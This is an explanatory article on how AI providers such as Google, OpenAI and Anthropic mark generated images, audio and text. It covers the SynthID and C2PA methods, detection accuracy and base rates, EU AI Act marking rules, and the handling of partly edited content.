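To decide how unusual a picture's score is, Google compares it with the scores of pictures it set aside for this purpose. Suppose it has 9,999 unmarked pictures, and four of them score at least as high as the picture under test. The estimated probability of such a score without a watermark is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. If the allowed false-positive rate is 0.1%, the detector would flag the picture. Google can make the same comparison with marked pictures, and the detector can return "uncertain" when the evidence is too weak either way.

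The company can update this reference collection without retraining the detector, for example when a new generator produces unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It can also replace the detector at any time. Changing the encoder is harder, because pictures with the old pattern stay in circulation and the detector has to keep recognising them. A company that rushes out a weak encoder to meet a deadline may have to support it for years.

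### Audio and video

The watermark encoder can't start on a single image until the generator has finished it. Audio and video services can watermark one part while they generate the next, which means much of the extra work need not delay the user. Gowal and colleagues note that researchers have published less about watermarks for audio and video than for images.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short recordings, which contain little signal. OpenAI recommends checking audio clips of between 10 and 60 seconds and warns that its detector may miss a watermark in a shorter one. A voice assistant that answers in a few words may therefore produce speech too short for its watermark to be detected reliably.

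Meta released Video Seal, an open-source video watermark, in 2024. Google included it in the image test above, where version 1.0 had a true-positive rate of about 89% for changes of random strength and 77% for the most severe ones. It stores 256 bits, almost twice as many as SynthID-O's 136, which makes the task harder. The test used still images, so it didn't measure how well the watermark survives video compression and is weak evidence of its performance on video.

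### What the large providers attach

OpenAI added marking to its existing service in stages. It began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. It had also announced an invisible watermark for images and audio, but had not released one by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. The company was evidently quicker to adopt a competitor's watermark, Google's SynthID, than to finish its own. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that it added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July.

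By late November, images from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had both a Content Credential and a SynthID watermark in PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF formats. PDF files had only the Content Credential, and audio had only the watermark. C2PA supports MP3 and WAV, so those formats don't prevent OpenAI from adding Content Credentials to audio. OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

OpenAI's API marking does not cover models the company plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. Customers may receive unmarked images from these models until OpenAI withdraws them. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, coverage for OpenAI models depends on the model and the type of content.

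Google puts SynthID into all its AI-generated images, but in October 2025 only selected testers could use its checking service.

The published information on Meta and Microsoft is older and less complete. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that Meta said it used visible marks, metadata and an invisible watermark for its images, but that it had not released the watermark's detector. Microsoft had released an image watermark called InvisMark as open-source software, but this does not show that its own products use it. As signatories of the EU code, both companies must now provide detectors.

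Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to files such as PNGs and JPEGs that Claude creates, but only on services that offer Claude's file-generation features.

### Why use two layers?

A signed record can hold far more information than a watermark. SynthID-O's watermark holds 136 bits (17 bytes), which is enough for an identifier but not for a date, a model name, a signature and a set of certificates. But the watermark may survive a file conversion or screenshot that removes the record.

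Software can also use the watermark to find a copy of a lost record, as long as the company keeps one under the same identifier in a manifest repository. C2PA has defined a common interface for these searches, so one program can query several companies' repositories.

This lookup creates a new risk, because someone could copy the watermark from an AI picture to a real photograph, and the search would then return the AI picture's valid record for the photograph. C2PA suggests guarding against this by storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the signed record. The software compares the fingerprint with the picture under test, and if they don't match, the record probably belongs to a different picture. A provider that wants this protection has to keep its repository running for as long as the pictures circulate. C2PA also recommends letting creators remove their records from the repository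 or limit who can search them.

OpenAI's API reports the signed record and the watermark separately and gives no overall verdict. If a picture has a watermark but no record, the platform that requested the check has to decide whether that is enough to label it.

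## How is marking added to a language model already in service?

When a user copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, only the characters are copied. There is no file to hold a signed record, so any mark has to be in the wording itself. The European Commission's Code calls such passages free-form text and accepts a watermark alone for them. Text inside a PDF, Word document or HTML file can include metadata, so the Code asks for both a watermark and metadata in those formats.

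*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, proposes marking text by changing how the software picks each word. The method, SynthID-Text, shares a name with Google's image watermark but works differently. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. The paper also discusses three alternatives. A provider could store everything its model writes and search the store for matches, but it would have to keep a record of its users' conversations. AI detectors need no such record, but their accuracy varies, and they may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. Software could also edit the finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special Unicode characters, which can leave noticeable traces.

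### How a secret key influences a word

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), either "overcast" or "grey" would work after "The weather today was cold and".

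SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities the same but changes how the next token is randomly picked. For each new token, the software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a number called a seed. It uses the seed to compute a row of bits, each 0 or 1, for every token the model might write. The same key and four tokens always give the same bits, so a detector with the key can recompute them later.

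The software then holds a knockout tournament. It draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once, and pairs them up. In each pair, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, where the second bit decides, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. Three rounds need eight candidates. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate each token's chance of winning without drawing them.

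### A numerical example

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the tournament has only one round. The key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Grey" can win only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the probability of "overcast" rises from 40% to 64%.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a statistics paper on watermark detection, gives the general rule for one round:

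$$p'_w = p_w\,(1 + g_w - r)$$

Here p is a token's probability before the round, p′ is its probability afterwards, g is its bit, and r is the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. For "overcast", this gives 0.4 × (1 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.64. Each further round applies the same rule to the new probabilities.

In other sentences the bits will differ. If "grey" has the 1, its probability rises to 84%. If both words have the same bit, its probability stays at 60%. The four possible combinations of bits are equally likely, and the average of 36%, 84%, 60% and 60% is 60%, so over many contexts the model writes "grey" as often as it would have without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues proved that this holds for any tournament with two candidates in each match. Using more candidates per match makes the watermark stronger but no longer preserves the probabilities.

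The detector looks up the bits of the tokens that actually appear in the text. People who don't have the key choose words without regard to the bits, so the bits in their writing are 1 about half the time. In watermarked text, winners have a 1 more often. In the one-round example the average is 0.62, because the chosen word has a 1 with probability 0, 1, 0.84 or 0.64, depending on the combination of bits. The detector computes this average over the whole passage:

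$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and g is the bit of token x in round ℓ under the seed r. Checking a passage takes little compute because the calculation needs the text and the key but not the language model.

### Why length and free choice matter

The key can influence a match only when the two candidates are different words. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, this happens 48% of the time. If "grey" had a probability of 99%, it would happen about 2% of the time, and the average bit in that round would be 0.505 instead of 0.62. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key cannot influence the choice. Later rounds also contribute less, because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice of words.

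A watermark is harder to detect when the model is more certain of its next word, which is a problem for companies with strong models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. If that continues, the same watermark would become harder to detect as models improve.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages because random variation in the score averages out. With 30 rounds, a passage of 200 tokens gives the detector 6,000 bits. If those bits behave like independent coin flips, about one unmarked passage in 100 will score above 0.515 by chance. At 800 tokens, that threshold falls to about 0.5075. A detector using these thresholds would miss a watermarked passage that scores 0.51 at 200 tokens but flag one with the same score at 800.

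A company can also train a detector on examples to estimate the probability that a passage is watermarked, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some alternatives to the simple average work better. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, rejects the trained detector for legal and regulatory uses because it has no principled threshold that guarantees, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. A company could measure the error rate on a large collection of human writing, much as Google does with unmarked pictures. But that rate would hold only for similar writing, and a student essay may not resemble the collection.

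### Why the model needs no retraining

The watermark takes effect after the model has calculated its probabilities, so a company can add it to an existing model by changing the serving software. This is simpler than adding a watermark to an image model's decoder, which developers have to fine-tune. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, compares the watermark's key to a random seed, a number that programmers set to make a random process give the same result every time.

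Marking increased the time Google's Gemma 7B model took to generate each token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The tournament takes the same time whatever the size of the model, so the percentage increase is smaller for larger models.

Many services speed up text generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This makes adding a watermark more complicated. Dathathri and colleagues developed two ways to combine the techniques. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service down, while the other keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

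Repeated phrases can also make the text loop, because the key favours the same continuation whenever the same four tokens come up. The software avoids this by recording which contexts it has already used in a response and skipping the watermark when one returns. Separate answers to the same prompt still become more alike, which someone who requests a slogan ten times might notice.

### Claude

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026. It promised to include the watermark from the start in models launched in the EU on or after 2 August, and to add it to older models over the following months. The watermark applies worldwide because the company had no lasting way to limit it to Europe.

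In November, Anthropic's support page still listed four older models with only one of the three kinds of marking it tracks. By 3 December, the day after the EU deadline, Anthropic had added text watermarks to those models and to Opus 3, which was not on the November list. The table summarises the 19 models that Anthropic now lists. Direct access means Anthropic's own apps and API, and the cloud partners are Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

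| Claude models | Text watermark, direct access | Text watermark, cloud partners | Content Credentials in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Reliable only at default sampling settings | Reliable only at default sampling settings | Yes |
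| Opus 3 | Reliable only at default sampling settings | Not listed | Direct access only |

Sampling settings control how freely the software chooses among the model's candidate words. A higher temperature makes less likely words more common, while top_k and top_p limit the choice to the most likely ones. In November, Anthropic's warning about these settings covered only Sonnet 4.6. It now covers six models, so the older models gained a watermark with the same weakness.

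Lower temperatures weaken any watermark of this type. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would change the 60% and 40% in the earlier example to about 88% and 12%, and the candidates would differ 21% of the time instead of 48%. But Google designed SynthID-Text to work at any temperature above zero, and Anthropic doesn't give the warning for its newer models. The cause is therefore probably how Anthropic serves the six older models, though the company hasn't explained it.

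Suppose a business runs a customer-service bot on Haiku 4.5 and has lowered the temperature to keep the answers consistent. The bot's text may have no reliable mark. Under EU law, the business is responsible for marking that text because it offers the bot under its own name. It could restore the default settings or move to a newer model, but either change might alter the bot's answers.

Anyone can check a file for a Content Credential with Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker. Access to the text detector is still restricted, though it now includes some businesses that have to check their own output.

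Anthropic also states that the watermark contains nothing about the user. The published method has no room for a message such as an account number. But Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key matches. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, though outsiders can't rule it out without an independent audit of the keys.

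### Gemini, ChatGPT and others

After testing SynthID-Text on live users, Google added it to its Gemini chatbot in 2024, two years before any EU deadline. The published evidence concerns the consumer chatbots, but Google also sells its models to developers, who build their own products on them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI marks text. Nemecek and colleagues note that the company had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio. By late November, the company's developer guide described marks for images, PDF files and audio. These sources do not show whether ordinary ChatGPT answers had a watermark on 2 December, when the grace period ended and the duty to mark them took effect.

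Fewer vendors seem to have deployed text watermarks than InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) suggests. It reported in August that the major vendors had rolled them out, but in September Nemecek and colleagues described SynthID-Text as the only text watermark in use at consumer scale, and discussed only the deployments at Google and Anthropic. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral promised to watermark longer text when they signed the EU Code, but their signatures aren't evidence that the watermarks are running.

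Each company also has its own key, so a detector for Claude treats text from Gemini as unmarked, even though both use versions of the same method. Someone checking a letter therefore has to try one company's detector after another, as with pictures.

### Does the watermark make the text worse?

Google's live test is the largest piece of evidence on how watermarking affects quality. The company sent a random share of Gemini requests to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

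Twenty million responses are enough to reveal even a small general loss of quality. But the result averages all kinds of requests, so it could hide a loss in a small category such as programming. Google ran the test itself and published only the totals. In a smaller controlled experiment, Dathathri and colleagues asked people to compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and found no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

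Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect of the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures. Outsiders cannot compare Claude's text with and without the watermark, because users cannot switch it off.

Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They had each model answer 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it using the same random seed, and once without it using a different seed. The third answer was a control that showed how much two unwatermarked answers differ by chance.

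They first compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text. The watermark lowered it by 0.3% on both models. On Llama, changing the seed alone raised it by 1.5%, so the watermark had less effect than an ordinary re-run. An AI judge that didn't know which answer was watermarked rated most pairs as ties. The overall win rate for the watermarked version was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% would mean no preference. These results agree with Google's, though an AI judge may miss things that human readers would notice.

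#### Code

The researchers also generated ten programs for each of 364 programming problems and ran them through standard tests. With Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. With Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of the unmarked ones, a drop of 3.1 percentage points that is unlikely to be chance.

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat a difference of up to five points as equivalent. The margin of error for Llama extends slightly beyond five points, so the test did not fully establish equivalence for that model.

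A watermark that preserves the probabilities on average should in theory do no harm, but that average is over many possible keys. With one fixed key, the watermark always favours the same next token after a common code pattern, and that token may sometimes be wrong. This could explain the result for Llama, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. Many of the Claude users who objected to the watermark in August were worried about code. The evidence suggests a small loss at most on these two models, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of Claude, whose exact configuration is not public.

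### How often does detection work?

Nemecek and colleagues ran the detector on the same answers, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text. At 200 tokens, it detected 39% of the watermarked prose from each model. At 400 tokens, it detected 59% from Gemma and 56% from Llama. The detector for Google's image watermark found more than 99% of marked images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Watermarks were much harder to detect in code than in prose. Given one watermarked and one unmarked program, the detector scored the watermarked one higher only 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where chance would give 50%. For full-length prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. The programs were short and left few choices for the watermark to influence. Between 25% and 31% of them were identical, character for character, to the version without a watermark, so no detector could have told those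 pairs apart.

These results come from small models and the simplest detector, which averages the bits. Google's public software also includes a trained detector, and a company running its own service might detect more of the watermarked text. The newest models, though, may choose words less randomly and so leave a fainter watermark. The test questions were all in English. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of text watermarks in 11 languages in which both quality and detectability varied. No company has published detection rates by language for a live service.

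#### A base-rate calculation

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters from readers and checks them all with a detector for one company's model. The table uses the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, taking the higher figure for 400 tokens.

| Letters written by the model | Length | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 tokens | 195 | 95 | 33% |
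| 500 | 400 tokens | 295 | 95 | 24% |
| 100 | 200 tokens | 39 | 99 | 72% |
| 100 | 400 tokens | 59 | 99 | 63% |

If the model wrote only 1% of the letters, most flags are wrong at either length, so an editor who rejected every flagged letter would turn away more real readers than users of the model.

It is no easier to rule out that the model wrote a letter. The detector misses 305 of 500 watermarked letters that are 200 tokens long, so if it doesn't flag a letter, the chance that the model wrote it falls only from 5% to about 3%.

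Because of errors like these, the Code lets providers limit their text detectors to verified experts. Google's public detector can also return "uncertain", and Dathathri and colleagues showed that a detector that leaves doubtful cases undecided can reach a true-positive rate of 95% at a false-positive rate of 1% on the rest. However, some people who submit a passage then get no answer.

### The 200-token threshold

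Under the European Commission's Code, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, but not "very short text". Freshfields reads this as exempting text under 200 tokens. The Code requires a watermark even in text just above the threshold, although it notes that detection may be less reliable there than in very long text.

The experiments support that warning. A detector found only 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens, so the threshold sets the length at which the duty to try begins, not the length at which detection starts to work well. The provider of a chatbot that usually answers in two or three sentences could meet the Code without watermarking most of what the chatbot writes.

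The Commission's guidelines describe a narrower exemption, which covers short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words, image captions and interface labels. A paragraph of 150 tokens is much longer than a caption, so a company that hasn't signed the Code might find it harder to argue that such a paragraph needs no mark than a signatory, which can cite the Code.

A service doesn't know in advance how long a response will be, so it has good reason to watermark every response from the beginning. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models. For companies that do this, the length threshold matters mainly for testing, since they don't have to show that detection works on shorter passages.

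### Must providers mark source code?

Paragraph 68 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes source code from the detectability obligation. The exclusion covers anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or run, along with comments that form an integral part of the code. Nemecek and colleagues, writing about six weeks after the guidelines were published, argue that code falls under "the same detectability obligation as everything else". If it did, their experiments would mean that providers cannot meet the duty for one of the most common uses of AI.

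On the Commission's reading, the claim is wrong. It could still succeed in court, because the guidelines are not binding and Article 50(2) covers "text" without mentioning code. But a regulator is unlikely to pursue a provider for unmarked code when the Commission has excluded it in writing. The researchers' wider concern still applies to other text where the model has little choice of words, such as short factual answers that run past 200 tokens. The duty still covers such text, and a provider may have switched off the watermark for highly predictable text without telling anyone.

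Chatbots often answer programming questions with both code and an explanation. The exclusion for code probably doesn't cover the explanation, because it is ordinary prose. Web pages are harder to classify, because the guidelines exclude markup languages while the Code lists HTML files among the containers whose text needs marking. The two documents are consistent if the tags count as code and the article between them counts as text, but neither document states this.

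The exclusion makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a program, such as a teacher marking computing coursework. Even if the law required a watermark in code, the detector in these tests could rarely have found it.

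## How should partly generated or edited content be marked?

If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a tree from the background of a portrait, nearly all of the picture still comes from the camera. But it would get the same yes-or-no mark as a portrait of a person who doesn't exist. Text can have the opposite problem, since a detector may find no watermark in a ten-paragraph article if a chatbot corrected only one paragraph. A company that adds marking to an editing tool has to decide which edits need a mark and how much detail to record about them.

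### Where the EU draws the line

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic, so adding one AI-generated object to a genuine photograph can be enough to require a mark.

The main exception is for standard editing, where AI helps prepare existing content for publication without generating anything new. A related exception covers AI that does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Both depend largely on whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Section 4.3 of the guidelines gives examples of changes that qualify and changes that don't.

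| | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Grammar and spelling correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcripts of conversations | Summaries, rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Pictures | Noise reduction, minor cropping, removing red-eye or dust spots, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds, colourising black-and-white photographs | Face replacement, changes to body shape or skin colour, removing or inserting objects or people if this changes the meaning and substance |
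| Audio and video | Rescaling, limited stabilisation, small changes of playback speed | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice, realistic video of events that did not happen |

The exception applies to each output, so the same app may have to mark one edit and not the next.

The European Commission's (2026) May draft was stricter than the final text. It required marks on translations, blurred faces, deleted backgrounds and colourised photographs, all of which are now exempt. Turning a grey sky blue also needed a mark, whereas an extreme colour change now needs one only if it alters the meaning, intent and message. The law firm Covington wrote in its summary of the draft that translation and colourising would require marking. *EU AI Act Update*, a summary of the final version by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists translation among the exclusions. A company that designed its marking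 around the draft may have built more than it needed.

The case for exempting translation is that the ideas still come from the human author. But the model chooses every word, and a mistranslated quotation can change what somebody appears to have said. The list of examples doesn't explain why the Commission changed its position.

Removing objects is harder to classify. Erasing a protester from a news photo is an important change, but erasing a litter bin from a holiday photo probably isn't. If the protester is in the background, the edit could also pass as "deleting backgrounds", which is on the exempt list. The software usually has no information about how the user will publish the picture. Its provider can mark every removal to be safe, but then trivial edits get the same mark as deceptive ones.

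The deployer's duty to label deep fakes has a separate threshold. The Commission accepts that removing a passer-by from the background may not make a photograph a deep fake, but it is less tolerant of substantial background changes in journalism. An advertising photo could therefore have a hidden mark from the editing tool but need no visible label.

### How Content Credentials record an edit

The guidelines do not require providers to keep a history of changes, but signed metadata can hold one. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how, using the removal of a tree as one example.

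A record for a newly generated picture begins with the action "created". When a user edits an existing picture, the record begins with "opened" and identifies the earlier file by its hash. If the earlier file has its own Content Credential, the tool carries that record forward, so a viewer's software can follow the history back to the camera.

The tool then lists the changes. For the tree, it adds an "edited" action with the time, the name of the software and a code for the type of AI use. It can also give the position of the change, here a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high. A viewing program could outline that area. The same system works for a few seconds of a song, a face in part of a video, or three paragraphs of a PDF.

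The record lists pictures the user pastes in as components, and material given to the model, such as a prompt or reference image, as inputs. Prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises developers to get the prompt writer's consent before storing them.

The codes come from the vocabulary of IPTC (2024). These are the ones that matter most for mixed content:

| Code | When it applies |
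|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera or recorder captured a real scene |
| Human-edited media | A person edited it with non-generative tools |
| Algorithmically-altered media | Software sharpened it or reduced noise without changing the main content |
| Edited using generative AI | A generative model changed, corrected or enhanced it |
| Composite including generative AI elements | It combines several elements, at least one from generative AI |
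| Created using generative AI | A generative model made it |

IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that IPTC added a code for edits because the general code for composites was not specific enough. Inpainting replaces part of a picture, while outpainting extends it beyond its edges. IPTC's example is Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, which an artist extended into a much larger scene using OpenAI's DALL·E.

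Developers can still apply the codes inconsistently. C2PA's white paper uses the code for AI edits in the tree example, but uses the code for wholly generated media in another example, where a tool opens an existing picture and enhances it with AI. A developer could argue that this code describes only what that step produced, but platform software that searches for it without checking whether the record began with "created" or "opened" will classify an enhanced photograph as entirely AI-made.

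The history also includes only what the tools recorded. Marking the altered area is optional, because some tools don't work on clearly defined regions. If a component arrives without a record, a signer who knows that AI made it can declare so. Adobe's marketing assistant adds no record when a user combines two ordinary uploaded photos into a collage, according to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*. The assistant would presumably also treat an AI picture as ordinary if it had lost its metadata before the upload.

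Some edits can't be detected even in a signed file. C2PA lets signers leave data such as the location outside the protected part, so that people can remove it for privacy. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* summarises a study in which researchers changed the location in a signed photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and the signature remained valid.

### Watermarks that show where the edit is

The map of edits disappears with the metadata, so researchers have also tried to put this information in the pixels.

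An ordinary watermark covers the whole picture. If an app removed a tree from a portrait and then ran the result through an encoder like Google's, a detector would respond as it does to a fully generated image. The app could instead use a local watermark to mark only the patch where the tree had been, and the detector would return both the hidden message and the area that contains it. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, calls local watermarks the leading approach to tracing individual objects within a picture. Meta's Watermark Anything can locate watermarked areas in this way.

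Tamper localisation instead marks the authentic photograph. A news agency, for example, hides a pattern across the whole picture before publishing it. A later edit destroys the pattern in the area it changes, and the agency's software finds the gap. The gap shows that somebody changed the picture there, but not whether they used AI. The method also doesn't work on photographs that nobody marked in advance, including most of the pictures that users upload to an AI editor.

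A watermark that identifies the source should survive compression, but one that locates edits has to break when somebody changes the picture. *TAG-WM* (2025) describes an earlier system, EditGuard, that embeds one watermark for each purpose and reads them separately. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tries to add a third function, restoring the original picture exactly. It can check the picture's integrity if the file has had no lossy compression. After lossy compression, it can still identify the source and locate the altered area.

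*Where is the Watermark?* (2025) argues that Watermark Anything's watermark is too durable for forensic work, because it can survive changes that badly degrade the picture. The paper proposes checking an image block by block. For speech, it points to AudioSeal, which can locate a watermark down to individual audio samples, so a detector could show which parts of a long recording contain AI speech.

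The AI Act does not require marks to show where an edit is. A company that has to retrofit an image editor quickly will therefore probably watermark the whole picture and give the edit's location only in the signed record.

### Why a little AI text is hard to find

Google's text watermark, like the version in Claude, gives the model's words slightly higher scores on average than words chosen without the key. Words that a person mixes in add only noise. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) analyzes such mixed text and finds that detectors that simply add up the scores become substantially weaker on it.

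The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Let a marked token score δ more than an unmarked one on average, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single token's score. If a fraction f of a passage's T tokens is marked, the average score rises by fδ. The random variation in that average is σ/√T. Detection depends on the ratio of the two:

$$z=\frac{f\,\delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{f^{2}T}$$

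To keep z the same, f²T has to stay the same, so the required length grows as 1/f². If only half of the tokens are marked, the passage must be four times as long as a fully marked one. The effective length, f²T, is the length of a fully marked passage that would be equally easy to detect.

| Share of tokens marked | Length needed to match 200 fully marked tokens | Approximate English words |
|---|---|---|
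| 100% | 200 tokens | 150 |
| 50% | 800 tokens | 600 |
| 25% | 3,200 tokens | 2,400 |
| 10% | 20,000 tokens | 15,000 |

In their tests, Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% of fully marked 200-token texts. If a person had written half of the tokens, the rate would fall to about 10%, assuming that the average scores follow a normal distribution.

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and equally variable, and that the detector averages the whole passage. Human editing can weaken the signal more than the number of changed words suggests. The seed for each token depends on the previous four, so changing one token also spoils the signal in the next four. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% keep their signal (0.9⁵), and the passage must be almost three times as long. If they replace 25%, only about 24% keep it, and the passage must be nearly 18 times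 as long.

The loss is smaller if the AI text forms a block. A detector that checks only the one AI paragraph in a long article finds nearly every token marked. But the paragraph's location isn't known in advance, so the detector has to test many stretches of text. Each test adds a chance of a false match, so the threshold must be stricter. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) proposes a method for finding such blocks and tests it on text with 10% or 25% of the tokens edited. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates what share of a text is marked without having to find the marked parts. An estimate of 20% would be more useful to an editor than a result showing only that the text contains a mark.

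#### Proofreading with Claude

When Claude proofreads an essay, it copies nearly every word. The watermark can influence only the corrections, and Anthropic warns that these may be too few to detect. Suppose an essay has 1,300 tokens (about 1,000 words) and Claude freely chose 40 of those tokens. The effective length is 40² / 1,300, or about 1.2 tokens, so a detector that averages the token scores has no realistic chance of finding the watermark.

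In August, Axios warned communications teams that using Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could give it an AI signature. Light proofreading is unlikely to do this, but Anthropic confirms that translations contain the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Marking translations goes beyond what the Commission requires.

Heavily edited text falls between fully generated and lightly edited text. If Claude chose half of the tokens in an 800-token press release, its effective length would be 200 tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no one knows how often detectors flag human writing that Claude has edited.

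Signed metadata does not decline gradually in this way. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that a Content Credential shows that Claude may have made or processed a file, but not who created its contents. If Claude converted a person's drawing from PNG to JPEG, the new file could have the same kind of record as a drawing by Claude.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

In the spring of 2024, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to posts on its social networks when the uploader declared AI use or the file had standard AI metadata. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. One of them, former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected that a cropping tool in Adobe's software had triggered it.

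Meta acknowledged that the label was appearing on photographs with minor AI changes, such as retouching. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label for AI-edited content into a menu on each post and kept the visible label for AI-generated content.

In the retouching cases, the metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool. The mistake was to turn every such record into a label that most people would take to mean that the whole picture was artificial. "AI info" fits both generated and edited content but is less informative. The September change used more of the available information and kept small corrections from getting a prominent label. But whether AI generated or edited a picture is a poor guide to how misleading it is, since a face swap is an edit and can be more deceptive than a fully generated landscape.

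The EU had a similar difficulty with its Code of Practice. According to Freshfields, the first draft, from December 2025, required deployers to classify deep fakes and certain published texts as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". Many works would have been hard to classify, such as a film scene with real actors, a generated street and a cloned voice. The final Code drops this requirement.

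The Code still offers one icon for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that deployers can supplement with an interactive layer of detail. User tests in several member states found that icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand. An honest publisher can use the icons to show that AI only changed a picture, but they are voluntary, so nobody has to choose between the two categories.

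### When the record and the watermark disagree

An edited picture can have an AI generator's watermark and a valid signed record that doesn't mention AI. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that this doesn't require a forged signature, only a record that leaves out the picture's AI origin. The researchers signed their test files with self-made certificates, so software that checks for a trusted signer should still have warned the viewer. They argue that a commercially trusted certificate would have the same weakness, because a signature protects a statement from later changes but doesn't ensure that it is complete.

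This can also happen when nobody intends to deceive. Someone saves an AI picture from a website that has removed its metadata, then brightens it in an editor that supports Content Credentials. The editor has no information about where the picture came from, so it records a human edit and signs the result, while the generator's watermark may still be in the pixels. Both marks are accurate, since AI made the picture and a person brightened it.

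Conversely, content may have a record of AI use but no detectable watermark. The tool may never have added one, or a later edit may have damaged it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing any signal in the pixels with diffusion model edits.

When a picture's watermark and its provenance record disagree, evidence of AI involvement in one should usually count for more than its absence in the other. If the detector finds an AI watermark and the record doesn't mention AI, a generator was probably involved at some point. The case is harder when the detector finds an AI watermark but the picture has a trusted camera record with no AI edit in its history. The detector may be wrong, or someone may have copied a watermark onto a real photograph. Someone may also have photographed an AI picture on a screen, in which case the camera's record is true but misleading.

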